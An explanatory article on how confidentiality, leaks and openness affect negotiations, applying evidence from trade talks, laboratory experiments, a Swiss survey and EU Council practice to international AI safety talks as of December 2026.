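# Confidentiality and Leaks in Negotiations over AI Safety

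## How confidential negotiations work, and where AI safety is being negotiated

AI safety negotiations are talks in which governments, international bodies and AI companies try to agree on limits and precautions for powerful AI systems, such as which tests a developer must run before releasing a model, which incidents it must report and who may inspect its data centres. Most of the attention goes to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Like most diplomacy, these talks are largely confidential, meaning the parties agree that outsiders will not see what they say or write, either for a time or permanently. A leak is the unauthorised disclosure of a negotiating text, position or conversation by someone who had access to it, and it can expose an unfinished draft to the press. Whether leaks help or harm the talks is disputed. No study has measured their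 effect on AI safety talks specifically. The evidence comes from trade, climate and arms negotiations, from experiments and from theory, so applying it to AI is an inference.

### What the parties keep secret

Negotiators can hide four different things, and they hide them from different people.

Secrecy goes further than confidentiality because it hides the fact that the talks exist. It usually takes the form of a back channel, a secret official line of negotiation beside or instead of the acknowledged one. Some deals seem to survive only while the talks are secret. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gives the example of the American and Iranian governments, which both appear to have favoured a trade of arms for hostages. Their negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

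More often the talks are public knowledge, and the parties keep secret only the draft texts and the record of who proposed what. A "leaked draft" in a newspaper is one of these texts.

Negotiators hide their minimum terms mainly from the other side. Putnam borrows the phrase "walk-away price" for the point below which a party would rather have no deal. Two delegations can keep their talks completely secret from outsiders and still conceal their walk-away prices from each other, because a side that learns the other's knows how far it can push.

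Technical data about compliance may also need to be kept confidential. Verification, which means checking that a party does what an agreement requires, needs facts that the party would rather not reveal. In an AI agreement, these might include how much compute (computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres) a company runs and what it uses it for. Such data may need protection for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas draft texts can become public when it is signed.

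### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam's article gives the standard account of why home audiences matter so much. It describes a national leader as playing a two-level game, with foreign counterparts at one table and legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. Any deal struck at the first table has to survive at the second. Putnam calls this survival "ratification" and uses the word loosely, so it can mean a Senate vote or trade unions declining to sabotage an austerity programme. A negotiator's "win-set" is the set of all deals that the home table would accept, and agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

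A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator who has it, because the other side can push for more. Negotiators therefore advertise small win-sets. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would need the votes of sixty-seven senators.

Publicity changes the size of the win-set, the range of acceptable deals. Putnam argues that when an issue becomes politically heated, it tends to rouse groups that have little to lose if the talks fail, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. Leaders can also seek publicity to try to enlarge the win-set. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the United States to increase the number of people who cared about the Versailles Treaty, hoping that they would carry it through the Senate. The tour failed, though one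 failure is weak evidence about whether the method works.

In a hypothetical negotiation, governments A and B are deciding how many days a company must hold back a new frontier model for outside testing. A wants a long wait and B wants a short one. A's legislature will accept 30 days or more, and B's will accept up to 60. Both would therefore accept any figure from 30 to 60, and the negotiators settle on 45.

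Now suppose the draft leaks early. Companies in B that had paid no attention start lobbying, and B's legislature will go no higher than 40. The workable range is now 30 to 40 and the midpoint is 35, a better bargain for B. If the lobbying drives B's ceiling down to 25, no figure satisfies both legislatures and there is no agreement. If the leak instead rouses people in A who want more testing, and they raise A's floor to 50, the midpoint rises to 55 and the commitment gets stronger. The effect of a leak therefore depends on which side's public reacts and how strongly, and a modestly stronger reaction can turn a better deal into no deal.

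Confidentiality can also hide agreement. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but could hardly have overcome opposition to it at home, so he posed as reluctant and, in the phrase Putnam quotes, "let himself be pushed". American officials occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. Either manoeuvre would probably have failed if transcripts of the talks had been published.

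### The closed-door argument and the case for openness

*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) presents the closed-door argument as a game-theoretic model. Unlike Putnam's mechanism, which works through the audience, this one works through the negotiator. People at home cannot be sure that their representatives are loyal to them, so representatives they can watch have a reason to prove their loyalty by taking tough positions, even ones that endanger the deal.

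In the testing example, suppose A's negotiator counts one point for each day above the 30-day floor, so a 45-day deal is worth 15 points, and counts 20 points for being thought loyal. If the talks are public, the negotiator can get the 20 points by demanding 70 days, which B can never accept. Conceding to 45 days looks weak and gets only 15. The negotiator therefore holds out, and both countries lose a deal that each would have ratified. If the talks are confidential, the public sees only whether there is an agreement. A failure could mean the negotiator was firm or clumsy, so it adds perhaps 5 points of reputation, and the 45-day deal becomes the better choice.

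This example depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the home audience doesn't know the other side's limits, because citizens who knew that B would never go above 60 would see that the demand for 70 was just for show. The second is that the negotiator cares a good deal about appearances. If seeming loyal were worth 10 points instead of 20, the deal would go through even if the talks were public.

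Other models also predict tougher bargaining in public, but for different reasons. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, constituents are unsure of their agent's skill rather than loyalty, and less skilled agents bargain more aggressively when watched. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents can call off open talks after a rejected offer. This makes the other side less inclined to reject offers, so the watched agent benefits from bargaining harder. Tough public positions therefore need not wreck a negotiation, and how often they do is an empirical question.

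The first argument for openness, which Stasavage grants, is that officials are easier to hold to account when people can see what they did. Suppose A's negotiator secretly prefers short waits, perhaps with a future job at an AI company in mind, and settles for 31 days when 45 was on offer. If the talks are confidential, the public sees a ratifiable deal and never learns that A could have had 14 more days.

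Confidential negotiations can also hurt people who are left out of them. Agranov and Tergiman, in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, ran an experiment in which subjects who had to compete for favours from those in power used private messages to make side deals. When all communication had to be public, competition fell and the outcomes became more equal. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* uses product-level trade flows to study disputes at the World Trade Organization. It argues that private consultations, which are meant to help states settle, also let them strike deals at the expense of others. One could plausibly infer that private AI negotiations might likewise produce a testing standard that suits the two or three countries with frontier developers and leaves everyone else with the risk.

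Outside expertise matters more in AI than in many fields because few of the officials writing the rules have built the technology. An engineer who reads a draft may notice that its definition of a covered model is easy to dodge. People may also be more willing to accept rules as legitimate if they could follow how the rules were made, though this is the hardest argument for openness to test.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because openness comes in degrees. Transparency in process lets outsiders see who said and proposed what during the negotiation. Transparency in rationale gives them the result and the reasons for it, but not the exchanges that led there. The closed-door argument applies to transparency in process and has little force against publishing reasons, although reasons alone would not expose the negotiator who settled for 31 days.

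### Leaks, plants and whistleblowing

Some apparent leaks are what the law professor Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, calls "plants", information that a government releases on purpose and lets pass for a leak. A plant lets a government speak to foreign and domestic audiences at once without taking official responsibility for the message, and Pozen links the practice to Putnam's two-level games. The practice is routine, and one White House official told Pozen that for significant national security announcements "there is a structured layout of how we will do the leaking".

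Pozen uses the term "pleaks" for disclosures that fall between the two, such as when a senior official has general permission to talk to a reporter but nobody has cleared the specific remarks. He thinks most unattributed disclosures in Washington fall somewhere in this middle. In a survey from the mid-1980s, 42 per cent of the current and former senior US officials who responded said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. Yet the federal government brought only about a dozen prosecutions over media leaks in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917. Pozen argues that the government tolerates real leaks because they make plants credible. If every real leaker went to prison, readers would conclude that any remaining disclosures were official.

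Whistleblowing differs from leaking in its purpose, which is to expose apparent wrongdoing, and usually in who receives the information. US whistleblower laws protect federal employees who report abuses to designated officials or congressional committees, but they never permit giving classified information directly to the press. An official who gives a journalist a draft AI agreement because its terms are too weak is therefore a leaker, even if the motive is public-spirited. Pozen writes about American national security secrets, and company staff and treaty delegates work under other rules. But in AI negotiations too, when a draft appears in a newspaper, the other delegation probably cannot easily tell whether a clerk or a minister decided to release it, or whether no particular person did.

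### Trust between whom?

That uncertainty affects trust between negotiators, which is each side's belief that the other will keep confidences and mean what it offers. A leak can damage this trust even when the suspected government is innocent. Public trust is citizens' belief that those negotiating for them act properly. A leak may lower it if the draft looks bad, or raise it if the draft shows officials fighting for what they promised. The same leak can therefore damage trust between negotiators while raising public trust.

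Neither is the same as trust that an agreement will be kept. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, which is cheating, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator sincerely promises something but cannot deliver it at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Confidentiality can make involuntary defection more likely, which its defenders tend to overlook. Putnam notes that negotiators who knew for certain what their side at home would accept would never sign a deal it would reject. A negotiator who has shown nobody the draft is less sure what that side will accept.

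The Bonn parties managed with little formal protection. Their deal set no sequence or conditions, and Germany and Japan enacted their side more than six months before the American president acted on oil prices. But budgets and oil prices are public, while outsiders cannot see what a company trains inside a data centre, so the parties to an AI agreement probably need more verification to trust that it will be kept.

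### An open forum: the UN Global Dialogue

The clearest case of openness in AI diplomacy is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. Its mandate, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, is to hold open, transparent and inclusive discussions. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All member states may attend, and the United Nations' page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, alongside companies, academics and civil society.

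The UN publishes national statements and machine-made transcripts of sessions, which outsiders have used to compare governments' positions. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, a difference that would have been much harder to see in a closed process.

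The Dialogue has produced little by comparison. The co-chairs issued an 18-page summary in September, and UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four broad areas of convergence, including the need to protect children and the point that no single government or company can govern AI alone. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives the forum legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. The output is limited because the Dialogue exists to discuss rather than to draft a treaty, and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, not because statements were published.

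Pressure for something firmer is growing. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres, who is about to leave office, urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If states take up the call, they will have to negotiate a text, and the reasons for negotiating in private will then apply to the UN as well.

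### Where the talks take place, as of December 2026

AI safety also comes up elsewhere, for instance at the G7 and in the World AI Cooperation Organization that China is setting up, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed. The main forums are these:

- The AI summits, which Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted in turn, publish their final declarations, but governments prepare the wording in private. A draft of the Paris statement of 2025 leaked.
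- The UN Global Dialogue is the most open of the five, with public statements and transcripts, and it negotiates the least.
- The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a binding treaty with a public text. Governments did much of the drafting in sessions closed to civil society.
- The US–China dialogue is the most closed. The public depends largely on each side's readout, a government's own summary of a private meeting.
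- Company commitments are public as promises, while most of the evidence that would show whether companies keep them stays inside the firms or with government testers. In the United States, as Tanner and colleagues describe, an executive order of June 2026 makes early government access to new models voluntary and leaves it to a classified process to decide which models it covers.

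## Studies that measure what leaks and openness do

Researchers can seldom sit in on confidential negotiations, so the best measurements of leaks and openness come from settings that are easier to study. In an economics laboratory, students played committee members who could leak. In a Swiss survey, voters judged a minister after reading about a leak. In Brussels, political scientists counted how often EU ministers left the recorded session to talk over lunch. None of these studies involved AI or rival states.

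### A committee whose members might leak

Many nominally confidential committees have members who could talk to outsiders. In *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, Fehrler and Hahn (2020) modeled such a committee as a game and then paid people to play it. The *Journal of Politics* published a revised version in 2023.

In the model, a society has to decide on a project that may help some people and hurt others. Fehrler and Hahn give the example of a free-trade agreement in an economy with two private sectors, say farming and manufacturing, and a public sector. The agreement might help one private sector and hurt the other, or it might hurt everyone, and at first nobody knows which will happen. When one private sector wins, it gains more than the other loses, and the public sector collects extra tax.

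In the main version of the experiment, the winning sector gained 15 points, the losing sector lost 5 and the public sector gained 5. An agreement that hurt everyone cost each sector 27. Each of the two lopsided outcomes had a 40 per cent chance and the bad one had 20 per cent, so approving the agreement blindly would lose 1.4 points per sector on average. The decision then goes through five steps:

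1. Three experts, one for each sector, each have a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth.
2. The experts meet. Anyone who knows the truth can prove it to the others or keep quiet, but nobody can lie about it.
3. The experts vote, and the majority's recommendation goes to two decision-makers, one from farming and one from manufacturing.
4. If leaks are possible, any expert who knows the truth can now pass it to the decision-makers. The leaker pays 2 points and the other two experts pay 1 each, which stands for the prestige they lose when the committee fails to keep a confidence.
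5. The agreement goes ahead only if both decision-makers approve.

Suppose the agreement favours farming. If nobody can leak, the farming expert or the public-sector expert shares the evidence, and together they outvote the manufacturing expert. The decision-makers see only the recommendation. Manufacturing's decision-maker cannot tell whether his sector will gain 15 points or lose 5, and he approves because the chances are even. Confidentiality works here partly because the losing side doesn't know it is losing. Both sectors gain over many such agreements, but in a single large one manufacturing would approve its own loss.

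If the experts can leak, manufacturing's expert does so once she has heard the evidence, because she would lose 5 points if the agreement passed and only 2 by leaking. Manufacturing's decision-maker then uses his veto. The farming expert can see this coming, so she keeps her evidence to herself and hopes that manufacturing's expert knows nothing. The public-sector expert, who wants whatever is best overall, keeps quiet for the same reason. If the evidence comes out anyway, even the farming expert votes against the agreement, because a favourable recommendation would only provoke a leak that loses her a point.

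With these numbers, the model predicts that a truly confidential committee passes every agreement that benefits society as a whole. When leaks are possible, only half pass, namely those where the losing sector's expert does not know the truth. A public committee also passes half, because the losing sector's expert can present the evidence in open session. Fehrler and Hahn call this shortfall a status quo bias, a tendency to keep things as they are even when a change would benefit the group.

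In the model's equilibrium, nobody leaks, because the experts have already adjusted to the possibility. Fear of leaks may therefore have shaped a negotiation in which nobody leaked, and outsiders who count leaks will miss that effect.

The prediction also holds only if the leaker loses less by leaking than she would from the project. If manufacturing's expert lost 6 points for leaking instead of 2, she would let the agreement pass, and the committee would go back to behaving like a confidential one. So punishing leakers could work in principle. But an industry or a ministry can lose a great deal from a treaty, and the American government's reluctance to prosecute leakers, which Pozen documents, suggests that people usually lose little by leaking.

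### What people did in the laboratory

Fehrler and Hahn ran the experiment with 270 people, 90 in each of three regimes: confidential, confidential with possible leaks, and public. Each person played ten counted rounds with the payoffs above and ten with a more divisive set, in which the winning sector gained 12 points and the losing sector lost 10. Points became money at 20 cents each. The main results from Fehrler and Hahn were:

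| | Confidential | Leaks possible | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a beneficial project that experts shared with the committee | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| Projects adopted, main payoffs | 59% | 29% | 18% |
| Projects adopted, divisive payoffs | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| Welfare in points, main payoffs | 4.49 | 1.74 | 1.29 |
| Welfare in points, divisive payoffs | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

With the main payoffs, the possibility of leaks cut the adoption rate in half. As the model predicted, experts shared about as little evidence when leaks were possible as when the committee was public. The model also predicted equal adoption rates for those two regimes, but the public committee adopted fewer projects. When the truth had not come out, decision-makers in the public regime followed the vote of their own sector's expert and ignored the other two. If their experts disagreed, one of the decision-makers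 usually said no.

People were also much less calculating than the model assumes. In the leak regime, more than half of the experts who knew that a project favoured their own sector said so, whereas the model predicts that none would. This was a mistake, because silence would have raised the chance of adoption by 7 to 10 percentage points. Somebody leaked in 47 per cent of the rounds with a beneficial project, and after a leak the decision-makers almost never followed the committee's recommendation. Yet an expert who knew that a recommended project would help the others and hurt her leaked in only about 60 per cent of cases.

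With practice, fewer experts from winning sectors revealed their evidence. Their share fell by 16 percentage points between the first five and last five rounds, while the leak rate stayed near 60 per cent. Professional negotiators have had far more practice than the students in this experiment, so they may behave more as the model predicts, with fewer leaks and more silence, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

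The welfare figures count only the gains and losses from the projects. If they also counted the cost of the leaks, the figure for the leak regime with the main payoffs would fall from 1.74 to 0.19. But with the divisive payoffs, the differences between the regimes were too small to rule out chance. Fehrler and Hahn chose those payoffs because they fall in the one range where, in theory, confidentiality can do harm. Uninformed experts may vote for a project because each considers only the cases in which her own vote would be decisive, so harmful projects pass too often. The experiment therefore clearly supports confidentiality only where the winners gain much more than the losers lose.

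*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) reached a similar result on openness. It modelled committee members who care about their careers, and found in the laboratory that openness made both discussions and votes less informative. Fehrler and Hahn also cite studies of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that debate became more scripted and members more reluctant to contradict the chair after the Fed decided to publish records of its meetings.

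### From the laboratory to talks between states

Several features of the model fit a treaty negotiation badly. The experts cannot lie, but a delegation can bluff about what it knows and what it would accept. The decision-makers see only a yes or a no, but a parliament that ratifies a treaty reads the text and can often work out who loses from it. The model also rules out compensating the losers, and Fehrler and Hahn say this assumption is why disclosure always stops a project. States can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, so a leak that shows one side losing on data-centre inspections need not prevent an agreement if that side gains elsewhere in the package.

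Disclosure in the model can only block a project, so every damaging leak is defensive, meant to limit or undo commitments under negotiation. The model leaves out offensive leaks, which are meant to push the parties towards stronger commitments. Real leaks can change a text as well as stop it. In March 2023 Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, complained on television that someone had deliberately leaked an early draft of a ban on oil and gas heating to undermine confidence in the government. *How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions?*, published in The Journal of Politics, recounts that the coalition sent parliament a substantially modified bill after three months of heated debate.

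The effect on what people say in the room probably does carry over to AI talks. Suppose a government knows from its own tests that frontier models are more dangerous than the public believes, and that a proposed limit would hurt its own industry. If it expects other delegations to leak, it has a reason to withhold the results, which would leave the talks with worse information. This is an inference from a laboratory game with student players, and it assumes that the government would otherwise share the results.

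Most countries still have few binding limits on frontier AI, so if the threat of leaks favours the status quo, it favours having no agreement. It would protect safety rules only where they already existed and the talks were about weakening them.

### A leaked bill and Swiss voters' trust

The laboratory committee had no public audience. The best evidence on how leaks affect citizens is *The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, a 2026 preprint that reports a survey experiment with 2,208 people in Switzerland.

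Respondents read a short invented news item about a Centre Party minister who had presented a bill on air pollution limits, which the federal environment office had drafted with an outside group. In different versions, the outside group was university scientists, environmental associations or industry associations, and the public learned about the collaboration from the minister's announcement at a press conference, from documents a newspaper obtained under the freedom of information law, or from a leak. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that the minister seemed trustworthy and that the process behind the bill seemed trustworthy.

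The information was the same whether it came out through a leak, a press conference or a freedom of information release, so any difference in trust reflects how people learned it. According to the *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, the leak lowered trust in the minister by 0.69 points and trust in the process by 0.76 points, compared with the press conference. Allowing for sampling error, both effects lie between half a point and one point. The leak's effect on trust in the minister was larger than the 0.55-point gap between people in severe financial difficulty and people who get along well. The freedom of information release had almost no effect on either rating.

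According to the preprint's abstract, leaks do more damage when the information is controversial, but the evidence for this is thin. The leak lowered trust in the process by about 1.0 points when industry associations had helped to write the bill, against 0.66 when scientists had. This difference is well within what chance could produce, as is the smaller difference in trust in the minister. The appendix also has a more elaborate model that accounts for whether respondents put the environment or the economy first, but only two of its eight relevant terms pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only just. The safer conclusion is that the leak did damage regardless of who had helped to write the bill.

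The leak lowered trust in the minister by about 1.0 points among people who intended to vote for the minister's own party, the Centre Party, and by about 0.65 points among everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for the freedom of information release, which lowered Centre voters' trust in the minister by about 0.6 points and hardly affected other voters' trust. Centre voters may have expected their party to volunteer such information and taken a forced release as a sign that it had something to hide, but they were not asked why.

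Several details limit how far the result generalizes. The German news item used the word *Datenleck* and the French one *fuite de données*. Both terms suggest a data breach more than an official passing a draft to a journalist, so some respondents may have marked the government down for poor security. Only 66 per cent could say afterwards how the information had come out, and people who had read the freedom of information version remembered it worst. If many readers missed the wording, the true effect of the leak may be larger than 0.7, and the absence of an effect for freedom of information is less certain.

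The experiment also had no version in which the collaboration stayed hidden, so it compares a leak only with other ways of telling people. A government deciding whether to keep a draft confidential wants to compare a leak with silence. The study therefore suggests only that a government that expects its draft to come out anyway would probably lose less public trust by publishing it first. Publishing first may be impossible in a negotiation, because the draft also belongs to the other side, and releasing it without their agreement would break a promise of confidentiality.

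An American experiment suggests that the contents of a leak matter more in a more polarised country. In *Leaking Trust*, Sparks and Hutchens varied whether an argument leaked from the US Supreme Court was liberal or conservative, and found that people's reactions depended mainly on their own ideology. If a draft on AI leaked, voters who care about the process might punish the government for losing control of its papers, while those with strong views on AI might react mainly to whether the draft was too weak or too strict.

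Neither experiment measured trust between negotiators. Swiss voters' ratings don't show how a foreign delegation would react to seeing its own confidential proposal in a newspaper.

### Lunch at the Council of the EU

Negotiators who are being watched can go and talk somewhere else. The closed-door argument, that being watched makes negotiators take tougher positions to prove their loyalty, leaves this out. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) looks for this behavior in the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments negotiate laws.

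The Council is useful to study because it went from closed to open within one generation. Until the late 1990s the public could not see its agendas, minutes or votes. When *The Guardian* challenged this secrecy in court, the Council argued that ministers would be less willing to abandon their national instructions if the minutes could become public. It lost the case in 1995. New rules in 2001 made public access to documents the norm, and the Council has streamed its legislative debates live since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

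Over the same years, the ministers continued to meet privately over working lunches. Each government has at least five people in a formal session but only one at a lunch, usually the minister. A European Commissioner and an official from the Council's secretariat also attend the lunch. Nobody takes minutes, circulates papers or listens from another room.

Kleine and Huntington compiled the informal breaks recorded at Council meetings from 1990 to 2019 and found that their use had increased substantially, especially at lunchtime. The increase was associated with the reforms that opened the Council to the public and with ministers' worries about hostile mobilisation at home, particularly Euroscepticism, which Kleine and Huntington tracked using sources such as party manifestos and opinion polls. Ministers often used the breaks to discuss controversial subjects.

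An earlier, incomplete conference draft by Kleine alone covers 1990 to 2018 and counts 2,270 Council meetings and 790 meal breaks, or about one meal for every three meetings. The share of meetings with a meal break rose around 1995, 2000 and 2005. In the draft's list of topics, foreign ministers mostly discussed conflicts such as the one between Israel and the Palestinians. Finance ministers tended to record only "the economic situation", but trade, taxation and the International Monetary Fund also came up often.

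The draft also shows how ministers can negotiate over lunch instead of in the formal session. In 2013, while agriculture ministers were negotiating a reform of EU farm subsidies, the chair interrupted the public session for lunch. When it resumed, the chair announced that the ministers had reached a compromise and summarised it without saying which governments had given way. EU law requires the Council to meet in public when it deliberates on draft legislation, and a senior official told Kleine that some of the secretariat's staff were uneasy about such lunches.

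The link between openness and lunches is a correlation, and other factors could explain it. The EU more than doubled from twelve members over the period, so ministers may have gone to lunch to get away from larger meetings as much as from the public. Crises such as the financial crash also made meetings busier. The draft records a sharp fall in meal breaks around 2013, although the Council did not become less open then. The counts also depend on what the secretariat thought worth recording, though senior officials told Kleine that this practice had not changed. The draft found only a weak link between lunches and conflict at home. The published article, which has an extra year of data, reports the link with Euroscepticism and is the better source.

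The study measures where ministers talked, but not whether the deals were better as a result. Kleine and Huntington, who conducted it, argue in *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (2024) that lunch conversations make agreement easier but reduce transparency. Openness may also help in some cases. LSE's *The trade off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* describes how public scrutiny can force governments to drop plainly self-serving arguments, which makes compromise easier even if the change is insincere. It acknowledges that publicity probably does make it harder for governments to change position.

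The harm to accountability is easier to see. Hillebrandt and Novak (2016), in *‘Integration without transparency’?*, studied how EU governments defend a private "space to think", especially in the European Council, where heads of government meet. During the Greek debt crisis, the German chancellor and the Dutch prime minister abandoned their hard line and approved new emergency funds, which broke an election pledge by the Dutch leader. Because the leaders left few documents and decided by consensus, outsiders could hardly establish what each had argued. Hillebrandt and Novak add that leaders can choose the timing and content of leaks from these meetings. The disclosures that voters do get may therefore be ones that suited someone who was there.

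EU ministers meet constantly, in the same building and under a common court, and will need each other's votes again next month, so meeting without minutes is a modest risk for them. Two rival powers negotiating over AI would have more reason to want a written record, because either might later deny what it had offered. The shift away from open sessions would probably still happen in talks between rivals, since it requires only that negotiators worry about an audience at home. If the UN Global Dialogue ever became a place to draft binding rules on frontier AI, the hard bargaining would probably move into unrecorded consultations, and the published transcripts would then be a poor record of who had conceded what.

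In the draft, Kleine doubts that opening the lunches to the public would help, because the conversation would probably move again, to somewhere more obscure. Kleine suggests that citizens instead ask for the reasons behind a proposal (transparency in rationale) and leave the early exchanges private. That would suit AI safety talks only if the reasons were detailed enough for outside experts to check, and a chair's summary like the one that followed the agriculture ministers' lunch would not be detailed enough.

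## Trade talks: 120 leaks and the EU–US negotiations

Trade is the field where researchers have counted real leaks between states. Governments negotiate trade agreements continually and under similar rules, so their leaks can be compared. *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (Castle and Pelc, 2019) presents the first dataset of such leaks. It covers 120 separate leaks of negotiating documents from 2006 to 2015, about one a month, and they became more frequent over the period.

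### Who leaks trade texts, and why

Castle and Pelc conclude that the leaks of trade texts in their data were disproportionately defensive (meant to limit commitments) rather than offensive (meant to strengthen them). This fits Fehrler and Hahn's committee game, in which only experts whose sector stood to lose had a reason to leak.

Leakers seldom explain themselves, so the evidence that their motives were defensive is circumstantial. Most of the leaks appear to have come from the EU. Castle and Pelc used election manifestos to track changes in EU parties' positions, and found that leaks were more common when the average party was more opposed to economic liberalisation. Defensive leakers would produce that pattern, because a complaint about a draft is more effective when many politicians are ready to take it up. But this is only a correlation, and trade agreements also became more ambitious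 over these years while documents became easier to copy. Either change could have produced more leaks regardless of the parties' positions.

The EU's large share may also simply reflect how many people there can see a negotiating text, including officials in Brussels and in the member governments (28 of them from 2013) and some members of the European Parliament. If access matters that much, an AI treaty drafted by dozens of states should leak more than talks between two governments, though this is an inference from trade talks.

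The finding about defensive leaks is harder to apply to AI. Trade commitments mostly limit what governments may do to companies, so environmental and consumer groups that want strict regulation gain from leaks that weaken the text. An AI safety agreement would commit governments to restrain companies, so the same kind of campaigner would want stronger commitments, and the defensive leaks would come from AI companies or from ministries afraid of falling behind a rival country. If people leak mainly because a commitment would harm their interests, leaks from AI talks should mostly weaken the drafts. If campaigners and their sympathisers are more willing to leak than companies are, the leaks should mostly strengthen them. It is hard to tell from trade talks which explanation is right, because the campaigners there were often also the opponents of new commitments.

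Castle and Pelc also found that leaks cluster around new kinds of legal provision. Gheyle and De Ville (2017) recount in *How Much Is Enough?* that world tariffs had fallen to a fraction of their early post-war level by the 1970s, and negotiators turned to differences in domestic regulation, including rules on public services, health and the environment. This shift helps to explain the clustering, because new provisions of this sort affect people who never cared about tariffs, and no court rulings yet show how they work in practice. Opponents can therefore describe the worst reading of them, and negotiators have little evidence to answer with.

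Nearly every clause in an AI safety agreement would be new in this sense, from the length of a testing period to the rules on who may enter a data centre. AI talks would therefore probably leak more than routine trade talks. But the new clauses in trade were often also controversial, so a new but dull clause on the format of incident reports might interest nobody.

### One text, leaked and then released

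Canada and the EU announced a trade agreement in principle in October 2013 but did not publish the text. Geist (2016), in *Industry Canada to Foreign Affairs After CETA Leaks*, describes how European objections to the clause allowing investors to sue states put the deal in jeopardy over the following months. On 5 August 2014 the Canadian government announced that officials had a complete text. Eight days later, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the German broadcaster ARD leaked more than 500 pages of it, and another 1,000 pages of annexes the next day. The EU published the full 1,634 pages on its website on 26 September, according to Wikiwand's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*.

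The press covered the same text twice, six weeks apart, which gave Castle and Pelc an unusual comparison. They found that the text attracted more negative coverage as a leak than as an official release. The Swiss survey experiment found a similar penalty in voters' trust, whereas Castle and Pelc measured actual press coverage.

Some of the difference probably comes from the order of events. The leaked version came first, so its most alarming passages were already familiar by late September. The official version came out a day after the Canadian prime minister and the president of the European Commission had presented the agreement at a summit in Toronto. Whoever publishes first also has some influence over which pages people read first. Brewster reported in *CETA text leaked by German media stokes trade deal’s critics* that ARD's news programme concentrated on the clauses about investors.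 So we can tell from the comparison that a leak got worse coverage than a later official release, but not how an official release on 13 August would have been covered.

Castle and Pelc also read trade officials' internal communications about the leak. Geist published some that were released under Canada's access-to-information law. The government publicly declined to comment on "purported" texts, while one official joked privately that the leakers were "scanning as fast as they can". Industry Canada asked the foreign ministry whether it could have a copy now that the text had leaked. Confidentiality had kept the department from seeing the full agreement, even though it covered subjects the department was responsible for. The same could happen in AI talks if a foreign ministry leads them and the officials who understand model testing work in another department, though a government can avoid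 this without publishing anything.

An earlier leak may have changed the trade agreement between Canada and the EU. In March 2014, campaigners said an analysis of a leaked investment chapter had prompted the European Commission to rethink key wording on investors' rights, according to the Council of Canadians' *EU concerns about investment in Canada trade deal* (2014). Campaigners have an interest in claiming credit, and the Commission was under pressure over these clauses from several directions. If they were right, this was a defensive leak that altered one chapter without stopping the agreement, which Canada and the EU signed in October 2016.

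### How the EU opened half a negotiation

Talks between the EU and the United States on a far larger agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), opened in mid-2013. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated for the member states. About 150 officials worked on the talks in 24 groups.

According to Alemanno (2016), in *What the TTIP Leaks Mean for the On–going Negotiations and Future Agreement?*, the US kept its negotiating texts and position papers secret and published fact sheets instead. It had followed similar rules in its Pacific trade talks, where the parties agreed to keep negotiating documents confidential for four years.

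The EU began almost as secretively. In June 2013 its governments agreed the Commission's negotiating mandate, which soon leaked. In May 2014 the Commission wanted to publish the mandate officially, but 11 member states blocked this, even though anyone could already read it online. Novotná (2017), in *Brexit, Elections and Discourse*, calls the decision "particularly ludicrous". The governments allowed publication that October. The Commission took most of the blame for the secrecy, though member states had insisted on it.

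Cecilia Malmström, who became trade commissioner in November 2014, went further. From January 2015 the Commission published its proposals on regulatory subjects, such as technical standards, but kept its offers on market access, including tariffs, confidential. The Commission reasoned that negotiators trade tariff cuts against each other, so showing an offer early makes it harder to change, and that regulatory proposals involve less of this trading. Members of the European Parliament could read classified texts in a special room but could not discuss the contents in public.

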